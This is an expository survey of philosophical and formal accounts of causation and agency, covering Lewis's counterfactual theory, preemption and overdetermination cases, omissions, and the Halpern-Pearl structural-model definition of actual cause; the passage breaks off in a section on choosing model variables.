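# Causing, bringing about and counterfactual dependence as accounts of agency and control

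## The agent, the outcome and three ways of connecting them

Theories of agency try to explain what it takes for an outcome to be somebody's doing, and theories of control what it takes for an outcome to be up to somebody. In both, an agent is whoever acts, usually a person but sometimes a group. An outcome, which logicians write as φ, is any state of affairs that may or may not obtain, such as a house being on fire or a man being dead. Questions about agency and control are old ones in ethics and in criminal law, where a court must establish that the accused killed the victim before it can ask anything else about the killing. They also matter to anyone deciding what to do, because it is hard to choose between acts without some idea of what each would lead to.

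Philosophers and logicians have connected agents to outcomes in three main ways. The agent's act may have caused the outcome, the agent may have brought the outcome about, or the outcome may depend on the act, in the sense that it would not have obtained had the agent acted otherwise. When a woman alone in a dark room turns on a lamp, all three relations hold. If a second person could have stopped her, or would have turned on the lamp himself had she not, some of these relations can hold without the others.

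### The three relations

Causing, in the sense used here, is a relation between one particular act and one particular outcome. Philosophers call it actual causation, or sometimes token or singular causation. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, explains it with a girl named Suzy, who throws a stone at a window and breaks it. The claim that her throw caused the breaking is about that throw and that window, and it implies nothing about stones and windows in general. The claim also depends on what actually happened. Suzy might have missed, and her friend Billy might have broken the window instead, but neither possibility changes what did break it. People mostly make such claims afterwards, when they are fairly easy to judge.

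Bringing about is a relation between an agent and a result. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, contrast "I bring it about that the computer is on" with a longer sentence which adds that I do so by pushing the power button. Logics of bringing about use the shorter form, which names no act and does not imply that the agent intended the result. These logics agree that whatever an agent brings about is true, but they differ over how strong the connection between agent and result must be. In the best-known family, the agent's choice must guarantee the result. This is a stronger condition than causing, as Canavotto (2020) points out in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, because a person can cause a result that somebody else could have prevented, but cannot guarantee such a result.

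Counterfactual dependence is named after the counterfactual conditional, a sentence of the form "if this had not happened, that would not have happened". Lawyers check for it with the but-for test. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1973 account of causation on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes his guiding idea: "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference".

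Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, reports two kinds of counterexample to what he names the simple theory, which equates causing with counterfactual dependence. Some authors hold that an outcome can depend on an omission that did not cause it, and many more hold that an act can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Hitchcock also suspects that everyday judgements of causation reflect no single coherent concept, only several factors that pull those judgements in different directions. If he is right, there may be no formal definition that matches every intuition, and a mismatch in one odd case is weak evidence against a theory.

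### Three cases

Much of the argument in this field relies on short examples. In Canavotto's shooting case, Alice shoots Dan dead. Beth, a bystander, could have saved him by hitting Alice's arm, but she stands still, petrified with fear. Dan would have lived if Alice had not fired or if Beth had hit her arm. Canavotto thinks a jury would have no doubt about Alice, since she pulled the trigger. But pulling the trigger did not by itself make Dan's death certain, because Beth could have interfered.

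Beth's case raises a further difficulty because her contribution was an omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) discusses a parallel case in which Anna does not water her plant and it dies. The philosopher David Armstrong denied that omissions cause anything. Others reply that causes are facts, and that it is a fact that Anna did not water the plant. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered a way to avoid the dispute. They took "she did not water it" to describe whatever Anna did in that time, such as taking a stroll, by contrasting it with watering the plant. On that view, "Beth did not hit Alice's arm" describes Beth's standing there.

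Two arsonists, Ann and Bob, each drop a lit match in a forest, and the house in the middle of it burns down. Either match would have been enough, so philosophers call this a case of overdetermination. If the fire had needed both matches, Ann and Bob would each plainly have made the difference, because the house would have survived if either of them had not dropped a match. As things are, the house would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, but not if neither had. Hitchcock discusses a similar case, in which two rocks hit a window at the same instant. He reports that most people judge both throws to be causes, though he allows that they may be parts of one joint cause. Lewis thought that such cases draw no clear judgement from anyone and so should not decide between theories.

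In the backup thrower case, Suzy and Billy stand ready with rocks. Billy lets Suzy go first, and her rock breaks a bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would still have broken. This is an example of preemption, in which one event produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. Almost everyone judges that Suzy's throw caused the breaking, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two dissenters, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens.

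In a more common version of the story, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses, both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) treats this version as the canonical illustration of preemption. When Billy holds back, there is a period before the bottle breaks when he is no longer going to throw, and if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air during that period, the bottle would have survived. When Billy also throws, his rock is on its way until the very end, so the bottle would have broken no matter when Suzy's rock vanished. Philosophers call the first case early preemption and the second late preemption, and some theories that can handle early preemption fail on late preemption.

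### Worlds, events and variables

Each of the three relations involves what could have happened as well as what did. We already consider such possibilities in everyday life. In *Modality*, Nolan observes that we are rightly angry with a careless driver who nearly hits us, because someone could easily have been hurt, and that when we make a decision, we choose among actions we believe are possible. To reason precisely about what could have happened, we need a list of the alternatives.

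Philosophers usually explain necessity and possibility in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a maximally specific way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. A proposition is necessary if it is true in every possible world, possible if it is true in at least one, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. Logicians write □φ for "necessarily φ" and ◇φ for "possibly φ". Each sign can define the other. For example, ◇φ means the same as ¬□¬φ, because φ is possible just when its negation is not necessary. The outcomes that theories of agency deal with are nearly always contingent, since no one can take credit for a necessary truth such as 2 + 2 = 4.

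Which worlds count depends on the kind of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives the example of "you cannot leave the palace", which may be true because the doors are locked. If the doors are open but you have promised to stay, you can leave in one sense and cannot in another. Modal logic handles this by letting □ range only over the worlds accessible from a given world, and logics of agency typically restrict it to the courses of events still open at a given moment. The shooting example already needs such a restriction, because the truth of "Beth could have hit Alice's arm" depends on what we hold fixed across worlds. It is true if we hold fixed only where she stood and how strong she was, but its truth is much less clear if we also hold fixed how frightened she was.

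For the three cases a coarse inventory is enough. Each has two agents with two options apiece, which makes four combinations.

| Agents and their acts | Both act | Only the first acts | Only the second acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice fires; Beth hits her arm | Dan lives | Dan dies (actual) | Dan lives | Dan lives |
| Ann drops a match; Bob drops a match | House burns (actual) | House burns | House burns | House stands |
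| Suzy throws; Billy throws | Bottle breaks | Bottle breaks (actual) | Bottle breaks | Bottle survives |

In both the arson and rock-throwing cases, the outcome fails to occur only when neither agent acts. The cases differ partly in which combination of actions is actual, and partly in what one agent would do if the other did not act, which the table leaves out. Bob would still have dropped his match if Ann had not dropped hers, whereas Billy, who in fact did nothing, would have thrown if Suzy had not. A list of alternatives therefore needs a rule for determining which of them would have been actual if an agent had acted differently. Lewis's rule ranks worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Causal modellers instead write an equation for each factor, so that one equation has Billy throw exactly when Suzy does not.

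The accounts also differ in the kind of thing they work with. Many philosophers of causation use events, meaning particular happenings at a time and place. How finely to divide events is a further puzzle. When a metal ball heats up while spinning on a hotplate, the rotation and the heating occupy exactly the same place and time, but only the heating warms the surrounding air, which is a reason to count them as two events. Logicians of agency more often use propositions, which they can treat as sets of possible worlds. The proposition that the house burns is then the set of worlds in which it burns.

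A variable in a causal model is in effect a question with mutually exclusive answers, such as whether Ann drops a match, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Hitchcock warns against representing two separate events with one variable. In his example, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and a backup would have done it if the assassin had not. Only one of them will poison the coffee, but a single variable with the values "assassin" and "backup" would hide the fact that the assassin's act stops the backup from acting.

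The choice can change the verdict on a case. If the outcome is a particular event, this shattering by this rock at this second, then Suzy's throw made a difference to it, because Billy's rock would have produced another shattering. If the outcome is the proposition that the bottle breaks, her throw made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast with a two-bulb lamp. Filipa sets a switch that sends current to the right bulb and not the left, and Phoebe turns on the power. Filipa affects how the room comes to be lit, and Phoebe affects whether it is lit. An outcome written φ covers only whether something happens, not how.

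### Four meanings of control

"She had control over it" can mean at least four different things, and arguments about control go wrong when the speaker slides between them.

Connecting an agent to an outcome may mean that the outcome depended on what she did. Or it may mean that she was able to make a difference, which can be true even if she did nothing. Beth, who stood still while Dan died, was able to save him. Canavotto describes several logics that define responsibility through this power to prevent, which an agent has if some action available to her would have guaranteed that the outcome did not occur. This condition is weaker than Canavotto's version of the but-for condition, which roughly requires that every alternative to what the agent did would have prevented the outcome. If Beth could also have screamed, to no effect, she would still have had the power to prevent Dan's death, but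 not every alternative to standing still would have saved him.

Control may also mean guaranteeing the result, so that it occurs in every alternative compatible with the agent's choice, whatever other people do. An agent can guarantee a result without making a difference to whether it occurs. Ann's match burns the house whether or not Bob drops his, but the house would have burned without hers because Bob dropped his too.

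Lastly, control may mean having guided the outcome on purpose. On a view that Herzig and colleagues trace to the philosopher Michael Bratman, desires lead to action through an intention, which triggers the act. Skill matters too. Anthony Kenny held that I am able to do something if I usually succeed when I try under normal conditions, as an expert dart player does with the bullseye. A beginner who hits the bullseye once did make a difference to where the dart landed, but the hit is no evidence of ability in Kenny's sense, and an expert who misses still has the ability. This is hard to reconcile with most logics of agency, which accept the principle that whoever does a thing is able to do it. Herzig and colleagues concede that no logic yet captures Kenny's notion satisfactorily.

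### Causal responsibility and blame

None of these four meanings settles whether anyone is at fault. Canavotto defines causal responsibility as the responsibility that comes solely from having brought about a state of affairs, whatever the agent intended or believed. Criminal law similarly distinguishes the guilty act (*actus reus*) from the guilty mind (*mens rea*). A court first asks whether the accused's act caused the harm, and only then whether the accused acted recklessly, knowingly or intentionally. Blame also requires that the agent caused something a moral or legal rule forbids.

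A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it, and can be held liable for a harm they did not cause. Suppose a patient dying of a terminal disease is given too much morphine because of a clerical error, and the overdose kills her. The person who gave the injection caused her death but may be blameless. When Suzy breaks the window, Hitchcock notes, we hold her morally responsible but make her parents pay because she is a minor, although they did not break it. Beth's case is harder. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had a duty to step in and whether terror excuses her. Whether she is causally responsible for Dan's death depends instead on which of the three relations a theory takes causal responsibility to require.

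## Counterfactual dependence

To apply the but-for test, a court has to judge what would have happened if the accused had acted otherwise. Nobody can observe this, and before about 1970 many philosophers doubted that they understood counterfactuals well enough to explain anything else by them. One early proposal was that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true when the striking, the laws of nature and the surrounding facts together imply that the match lights. But we have to choose which surrounding facts to include, because we want to keep the oxygen in the room and drop the fact that the match stayed cold. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, recalls Nelson Goodman's 1947 complaint that the facts worth keeping are exactly those that would still have held if I had struck the match. The proposal therefore explains one counterfactual using others.

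### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 avoided this circle by ranking possible worlds according to how closely they resemble the actual one. Logicians write A □→ C for "if A were the case, C would be", and call a world where A is true an A-world. In the simpler version, which assumes that there is always a single closest A-world, A □→ C is true when C is true at that world. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, did without the assumption. Suppose Suzy had thrown harder than she did. However small an increase we imagine, a smaller one would have been closer to the facts, so no world is the closest. His condition is:

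A □→ C is true at a world w if and only if either A is true at no possible world, or some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false.

On Lewis's account, A □→ C is true at a world w if it takes less of a departure from w to make A true along with C than to make A true without C. Lewis deliberately left the respects of similarity vague, but he placed two formal conditions on the ranking of worlds. Any two worlds must be comparable, with ties allowed, and every world must be closer to itself than any other world is. So if A and C are both actually true, A □→ C is also true.

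Collins explains the resulting logic by comparing worlds to towns. If the closest town with a restaurant has no bank, it does not follow that the closest town with a bank has no restaurant. Likewise, A □→ C does not imply ¬C □→ ¬A, so an effect can depend on its cause without the cause depending on the effect. Counterfactuals are also not transitive, so A □→ B and B □→ C do not together imply A □→ C.

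Lewis then defined causal dependence between events. Let O(c) be the proposition that event c occurs. For two distinct possible events c and e, e causally depends on c when O(c) □→ O(e) and ¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e) are both true. If c and e both occurred, the first counterfactual is automatically true, so only the but-for test remains, which is whether e would have failed to occur if c had not occurred.

He extended the idea to ranges of alternatives, which gave him a short account of control. A barometer measures air pressure because it would have given a different reading for each of many possible pressures. Someone controls an outcome when the outcome depends in this way on what she does, and what she does depends in turn on which outcome she wants. A driver controls where her car goes because, if she had wanted to go elsewhere, she would have steered differently and the car would have gone there.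 A single but-for dependence is not enough for control. Dan's death depended on Beth's standing still, but if she was too frightened to move, her standing still did not depend on what she wanted.

### Why the past stays fixed

A fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and then brings on a storm. The barometer's drop does not cause the storm. A counterfactual theory would wrongly count it as a cause if we accepted that, if the barometer had not dropped, the pressure would not have fallen, and so there would have been no storm. Lewis rejected the first step, from the barometer back to the pressure, which is a backtracking counterfactual. He held that if the barometer had not dropped, the pressure would still have fallen and the barometer would have been faulty. He admitted that people sometimes backtrack, and that some wordings invite it, such as "that would have been because the pressure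 was higher". His theory of causation needed only some legitimate reading of counterfactuals on which the past stays the same.

He could have stipulated that causes come before their effects, but he thought this a poor remedy. It does nothing about the barometer, which does drop before the storm, and it rules out backward causation by definition when physicists might have reason to propose it. He wanted the ranking of worlds to do the work. If the laws are deterministic, a world where the barometer stays up must either differ from ours throughout its past or break one of our laws somewhere. Lewis judged that a small, local violation, which he named a miracle, takes away less similarity than a different past does. The closest world therefore matches ours exactly until shortly before the barometer drops, and then diverges by a small miracle. (He later denied that this gives anyone the power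 to break a law.)

This leaves the question of why the closest world should not match our future instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Lewis's answer with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Gretta cracks an egg into a pan at 8.00. Her act leaves many traces, such as a shell in the bin, raw egg on her fingers and a memory. Lewis thought that a world in which she hadn't cracked the egg would need a separate miracle for each trace to match ours after 8.00, whereas preventing her from cracking it would take only one miracle.

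Elga used the same example against Lewis. If the morning ran backwards, the egg would uncook and leap up into its shell. But if a few molecules in the pan were in different positions at 8.05, the egg would not leap. Going further back in time, it would sit in the pan, cool and rot. In normal time order, this means that a rotten egg somehow gets into the pan, becomes fresh again and ends up as Gretta's breakfast. Everything from 8.05 on is exactly as it was, including the shell in the bin and her memory of cracking an egg. This history is extremely improbable, but apart from one small miracle it breaks no law. By Lewis's standards, this world is as close to the actual one as the world in which Gretta's hand stops at 8.00.

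Elga's argument damages Lewis's explanation of why dependence runs from past to future, but one can still use the but-for test with the past held fixed. Hitchcock, in his 2007 paper, takes non-backtracking counterfactuals for granted, while allowing that they may already contain some causal notion. A theory that starts from them may therefore not explain causation in terms of anything more basic. Several of Lewis's critics have instead tried to explain the direction of dependence through statistical mechanics or the perspective of an agent.

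### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

In the shooting case, Alice's shot and Beth's failure to hit Alice's arm both pass the but-for test. Lewis's 1973 theory covered only events, but he later allowed absences to be causes too, so Beth's omission counts as a cause just as Alice's shot does.

In the backup thrower case, Suzy's throw fails the test because Billy would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Billy's standing ready also fails, because Suzy would have broken the bottle even if he had not been there. The test therefore gives the same result for both children, although only Suzy threw.

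Ann and Bob both fail the but-for test too, since either match alone was enough to burn the house down. A court that applied only this test to each defendant separately would have to find that neither of them burned it down.

To handle Suzy's case, Lewis allowed causation to be indirect. A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which causally depends on the one before it, and c causes e if a chain leads from c to e. Suzy's throw is linked to the breaking by an intermediate event, her rock being halfway to the bottle. That event depends on her throw, and the breaking depends on that event, because by then Billy is no longer going to throw. In assessing the second dependence, we must not backtrack by reasoning that the rock would have been missing only if Suzy had never thrown, because then Billy would have thrown and the bottle would have broken anyway. No such chain leads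 from Billy's readiness to throw to the breaking.

Chains of dependence do not solve the problem of late preemption, where Billy also throws and Suzy's rock arrives first. The breaking does not depend on any stage of her rock's flight, because if her rock had been stopped at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. By Lewis's 1973 definition, Suzy's throw therefore did not cause the breaking.

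One repair is to treat the breaking as a fragile event, meaning one that could not have happened at another time or in another manner. Billy's rock would then have caused a different breaking. Lewis rejected this as a general policy. We ordinarily say that a postponed seminar is the same seminar. And if a man eats pudding before drinking poison and so dies more slowly, treating his death as fragile would make the pudding a cause of it.

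In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed instead that the bottle's breaking "quasi-depends" on Suzy's throw. In a world with the same laws but no Billy, the breaking would depend on a throw just like hers, and the process from hand to bottle is the same in the actual case. He came to doubt this because of cases such as one in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same instant, and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. Without the major, the same shout from the sergeant would have moved them. Their advance therefore quasi-depends on the sergeant's order as well, although he was not the one they obeyed.

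Lewis's last theory, from 2000, replaced dependence with influence. One event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner or used a lighter rock, the bottle would have broken a little differently, whereas a small change to Billy's throw would have changed nothing. Similarly, the soldiers would have done something else if the major had ordered it. But a large enough change to Billy's throw would have mattered, since his rock could have arrived first, so the theory needs a way to rule out changes that are too distant. It also seems to count too many events as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when the fire happens, but few people would say that it caused the fire. Causal modellers instead hold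 fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

### Dependence without causing

Jaegwon Kim, commenting on Lewis at the 1973 symposium on causation, pointed out that many counterfactual dependences are not causal. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing the two letters is part of writing the name and does not cause it. In Kim's best-known example, Xanthippe would not have become a widow if her husband Socrates had not died. But she became one at the very moment of his death, and no process had to travel from his prison to wherever she was.

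This is why Lewis required the events to be distinct. He later explained that distinct events have no part in common, which is enough to exclude the "Larry" example. Xanthippe's case is harder, because it is not obvious that her becoming a widow shares any part with her husband's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter condition, that neither event may imply the other. This excludes her case, because nobody can become a widow without a husband's dying. Yet whoever handed Socrates the hemlock made Xanthippe a widow, so an agent can apparently bring about an outcome even if the last link to it is not causal.

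Counterfactual dependence also counts too many omissions as causes. Suppose my flowers die while I am on holiday because my gardener did not water them. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so their death depends on her omission as much as on his. One response is to add a condition, such as that a cause must be abnormal, which would exclude the Queen's omission but not the gardener's. Lewis preferred to count both omissions as causes and to say that hers is irrelevant to most conversations. The same choice arises with Beth and anyone else who could have stopped Alice.

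### Chains that lead too far

Lewis can count Suzy as a cause in cases of early preemption only because his chains make causing transitive, so that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Transitivity has awkward results. Suppose Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, and she notices it, takes cover and survives. She would not have taken cover without the bomb, and once it was there she would not have survived without taking cover. So a chain leads from Billy's act to Suzy's survival, which makes him a cause of it. Collins, who credits the case to Hartry Field, calls the bomb a self-countering threat.

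Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001) gives another example, due to Michael McDermott. A dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and his bomb goes off. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and his pressing the detonator with that hand caused the explosion, but surely the bite did not cause the explosion.

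Defenders of transitivity can answer some of these cases by looking more closely at the middle event. The bite made the terrorist press the button with his left hand rather than his right, but the explosion depended on his pressing it at all, so the two dependences do not form a chain. This answer does not work for the bomb under the desk, because the bomb led Suzy to take cover rather than stay in her seat, and that same difference saved her. For cases of this form Lewis accepted the conclusion, which here is that the bomb caused Suzy's survival. He thought we resist it because we confuse what usually happens with what happened on this occasion. Bombs tend to prevent survival, but this one prompted the reaction that ensured it.

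Hitchcock replies that this reverses how we judge causes. To find the chain behind an early preemption verdict, we have to imagine a missile vanishing in mid-air while everything before it stays fixed, which is hardly ordinary reasoning. The chains in the counterexamples are easy to see. If people judged causes by looking for chains, they should find it easier to accept that the counterexamples are cases of causation, but they reject this. That is good evidence that we call Suzy's throw a cause for some reason other than a chain.

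### Production and dependence

Ned Hall has argued that "cause" covers two relations. In a case of double prevention, someone throws a ball at a window, and Suzy trips Billy just as he is about to catch it, so the ball breaks the window. Suzy prevented a catch that would have prevented the breaking. Her tripping Billy passes the but-for test, but no physical process runs from it to the window.

In a variant of the case, a third child, Biff, would have shoved Billy aside if Suzy had not tripped him. The trip, the ball's flight and the breaking are unchanged, but the breaking no longer depends on the trip. If dependence is enough for causing, then whether the trip was a cause is decided by what a bystander was ready to do. Hall finds it just as natural to think that causing is intrinsic, fixed only by the process itself and the laws of nature. No single relation can fit both ideas, so he distinguishes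 production, which is intrinsic and transitive, from dependence, which covers omissions and double prevention.

The division between production and dependence fits the running cases well. Suzy's rock produces the breaking whether or not Billy throws, and each arsonist's match helps to produce the fire, but neither outcome depends on any one person's act. Dan's death does depend on Beth's standing still, although she produces nothing.

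Jonathan Schaffer points out that a gun's trigger typically works by double prevention, because pulling it removes something that was holding the firing mechanism back. By Hall's standard, then, Alice surprisingly did not produce Dan's death by pulling the trigger, which puts her in the same category as Beth. No jury would treat them alike. Lewis made a similar objection using the emergency cord on a train. Air brakes work by double prevention and vacuum brakes by production, but a passenger who pulls the cord knows that she has stopped the train even if she doesn't know which kind of brakes it has. Hall's distinction may mark a real difference between processes, but it does not match the distinction between doing something and letting it happen.

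### Raising the chance

In the cases so far, the act and the circumstances together determined whether the outcome occurred. Suppose instead that a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks from a radioactive source within ten minutes, and that a dial sets the number of clicks needed. Somebody turns the dial so that an explosion becomes much more likely, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, but we cannot say that the bomb would not have exploded otherwise, because it might have exploded anyway.

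Lewis therefore restated causal dependence in terms of chance. For distinct actual events c and e, e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower had c not occurred. The deterministic definition is the special case in which the chance falls from 1 to 0. As before, a causal chain consists of one or more steps of dependence, now in this looser sense.

Preemption is again a problem, and a more serious one. Suppose both children throw. Suzy's rock arrives first and has a 0.5 chance of hitting the bottle, and Billy's has a 0.9 chance if the bottle is still standing. The chance that the bottle breaks is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.95. It would have been 0.5 without Billy's throw and 0.9 without Suzy's. If Suzy's rock hits, the definition picks out Billy's throw as the cause, because his throw raised the chance of breaking by 0.45 and hers raised it by only 0.05, even though his rock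 never touched the bottle. An act can therefore make an outcome much more likely without causing it, even when the outcome occurs.

### Two defences of the simple theory

Despite these examples, Hitchcock (2007) defends the simple theory, which equates causing with dependence, for a limited range of cases. He distinguishes a thing's default state from a deviant one, and calls a network of events self-contained, roughly, when nothing in it leaves its default state unless something else in it already has. In such networks, he argues, people's judgements of causation closely follow dependence. The network of Suzy, Billy and the bottle is not self-contained, because Billy throws if Suzy does nothing, so on this view it is not surprising that the but-for test fails there.

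Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, goes further and defends the simple theory for preemption itself, partly because scientific practice gives us reason to want such a theory. He grants that intuitions are firmly against the theory in the familiar cases, but he presents new preemption cases in which they are not, and reports experiments that confirm this. He attributes the difference to framing and reads causal claims as contrastive, so a full claim has the form "this rather than that caused this outcome rather than that one".

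On a contrastive reading of the backup thrower case, Suzy's throwing rather than nobody's throwing caused the bottle to break, but her throwing rather than leaving it to Billy did not. These claims are compatible, and both are claims of plain dependence. People who disagree about Suzy may only have different contrasts in mind. Northcott describes the experimental support for his account of framing as preliminary, and evidence of a framing effect does not by itself establish which frame we should use. The choice of frame would decide the verdict in Ann's trial, because the house would have stood if neither match had fallen but would still have burned if only the other match had.

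## Actual causes in structural causal models

Northcott keeps the but-for test and lets its verdict vary with the contrast. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead change the test to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. To make clear which facts may stay the same, they describe the situation with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations connecting them.

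### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables represent background conditions and get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable gets its value from its own equation. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) write a model as a pair M = (S, F), where S lists the variables and their possible values, and F contains the equations. A context, written u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable.

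In the backup thrower case, let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not. Let BT be 1 if Billy throws, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The context makes Suzy throw, and the other two variables have these equations:

BT = 1 − ST
BS = max(ST, BT)

These equations have a direction. BT = 1 − ST means that whether Billy throws depends on whether Suzy does, and we cannot rearrange it, as we could in algebra, to make her throw depend on his. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only acyclic models, in which we can order the variables so that none affects an earlier one. We can then solve the equations one at a time, so the context determines the value of every other variable. Here ST is 1, so BT is 0 and BS is 1.

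An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. After do(ST = 0), Billy throws, as his equation specifies, and the bottle still shatters, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test.

Interventions also deal with the barometer. Let P be 1 if the air pressure falls, B be 1 if the barometer drops and W be 1 if there is a storm, with B = P and W = P. The intervention do(B = 0) replaces B = P with B = 0, so the pressure still falls and the storm still comes. This is the answer Lewis wanted, and we get it without ranking worlds or imagining miracles. But we get it only because the modeller has already decided that the pressure affects the barometer and not the other way round. The equations are themselves causal claims, so a definition that uses them explains what caused a particular outcome in terms of other causal facts, whereas Lewis had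 hoped to explain causation in non-causal terms.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl first published their definition in 2001. They tightened it in 2005 because, as Halpern explains in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), the original put too few limits on the circumstances one could suppose when testing for dependence. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) contains a third version, which is both simpler and stricter. Let X stand for one or more endogenous variables and x for their values. X = x is an actual cause of φ in the model M and context u if and only if three conditions hold:

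AC1. X = x and φ are both true in M and u.

AC2. There is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X such that φ is false after do(X = x′, W = w).

AC3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC3 removes irrelevant additions to a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

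AC2 is the main condition. We may choose any set of variables W, but may hold them only at their actual values. We then imagine X being different while W stays fixed, even if the change to X would normally have altered the variables in W. If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test.

In the backup thrower case, we can put BT in W. Billy did not in fact throw, so we hold BT at 0 and set ST to 0. Nobody throws and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Her throw affects the bottle in two ways, by sending a rock at it and by stopping Billy from throwing his. Holding BT at 0 isolates the effect of her rock. Billy's not throwing is not a cause, because the bottle would also have shattered if he had thrown.

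This gives the same result as Lewis's chains without making causation transitive. In the case of the bomb that Billy plants under Suzy's desk, let P be 1 if he plants it, C be 1 if she takes cover and L be 1 if she lives, with C = P and L = 1 − P × (1 − C). Planting the bomb caused her to take cover, and taking cover caused her to survive. But if we set P to 0, she lives whether or not we hold C at 1, so planting the bomb did not cause her survival.

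For the arsonists, let A be 1 if Ann drops her match, B be 1 if Bob drops his and H be 1 if the house burns, with H = max(A, B). Both A and B are actually 1. If we set A to 0 and hold B at its actual value, the house still burns, so Ann's match is not a cause by itself. The same is true of Bob's. If we set both A and B to 0, the house does not burn, so the cause is the pair A = 1 and B = 1. Halpern calls each match part of a cause.

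The two earlier versions of the definition allowed W to take values it did not actually have, subject to a further condition. Under them, we can suppose that Bob did not drop his match. The fire then depends on Ann's match, so her match is a cause by itself, and so is Bob's by the same reasoning. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both earlier ones. He also observes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the 2015 definition. A court using that definition should therefore ask whether Ann's match was part of a cause. If it required a complete cause, it would have to acquit both arsonists, as it would under the but-for test.

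The but-for test is enough for the shooting. Let F be 1 if Alice fires, K be 1 if Beth hits Alice's arm and D be 1 if Dan dies, with D = F × (1 − K). Here F is 1 and K is 0. Setting F to 0 or K to 1 would save Dan, and either change alone is enough. Alice's shot and Beth's standing still are therefore two separate causes, and AC3 rules out the pair as a third.

### Omissions and normality

Omissions pose no special difficulty for a modeller. K = 0 is a value of a variable just as F = 1 is, so she need not decide whether Beth's failure to act was an event. But the definition then gives Alice and Beth the same status as causes of Dan's death. If we add a variable for each of ten other bystanders who could have knocked the gun aside, we get ten more causes. The Queen's failure to water someone's flowers likewise counts as a cause of their death if the model has a variable for it.

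A well-known example also suggests that no definition based on the equations alone can be right. An assassin decides at the last moment not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard has already added an antidote as a precaution. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, and here both happen. With suitable variables, this case has the same equation and the same values as the arson case. Yet most people would say that Ann's match helped to burn the house, while few would say that the antidote helped to save the victim. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causation must involve more than structural equations, and he proposed combining them with a theory of defaults, which describes what normally happens.

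In one form of this proposal, the modeller ranks complete assignments of values by how normal they are. An alternative can satisfy AC2 only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. To make the antidote part of a cause, we would have to imagine the assassin poisoning the coffee and the bodyguard doing nothing, which is less normal than what they did. In the arson case, we imagine two people not dropping lit matches, which is more normal than what they did. The ranking also distinguishes the gardener's omission from the Queen's.

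Whether Beth's omission is a cause depends on what "normal" means. If it means usual, and bystanders usually freeze when they see a gun, then hitting Alice's arm would be less normal than standing still, and Beth's omission is not a cause. If it means what people ought to do, the answer depends on whether she had a duty to step in. In both senses, it is more normal for Alice not to shoot than to shoot. Some theorists therefore use the ranking to grade causes instead of excluding them, so that Alice's shot can be a better cause of the death than Beth's omission.

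A court might not welcome this, because a ranking based on duties makes causation depend partly on fault. The ranking can also give the wrong answer in cases that the equations alone get right. To count Suzy's throw as a cause, we have to consider a situation in which neither she nor Billy throws, although Billy was determined to throw if she didn't. If the modeller ranks that situation as very abnormal, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

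### Choosing the variables

The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose that both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, which is the late preemption case that Lewis's 1973 theory gets wrong. If the model's only variables are ST, BT and BS, the equation is BS = max(ST, BT), and ST and BT both equal 1. This model has the same structure as the arson case, so each throw is part of a cause. The model doesn't represent the fact that only Suzy's rock hit the bottle.

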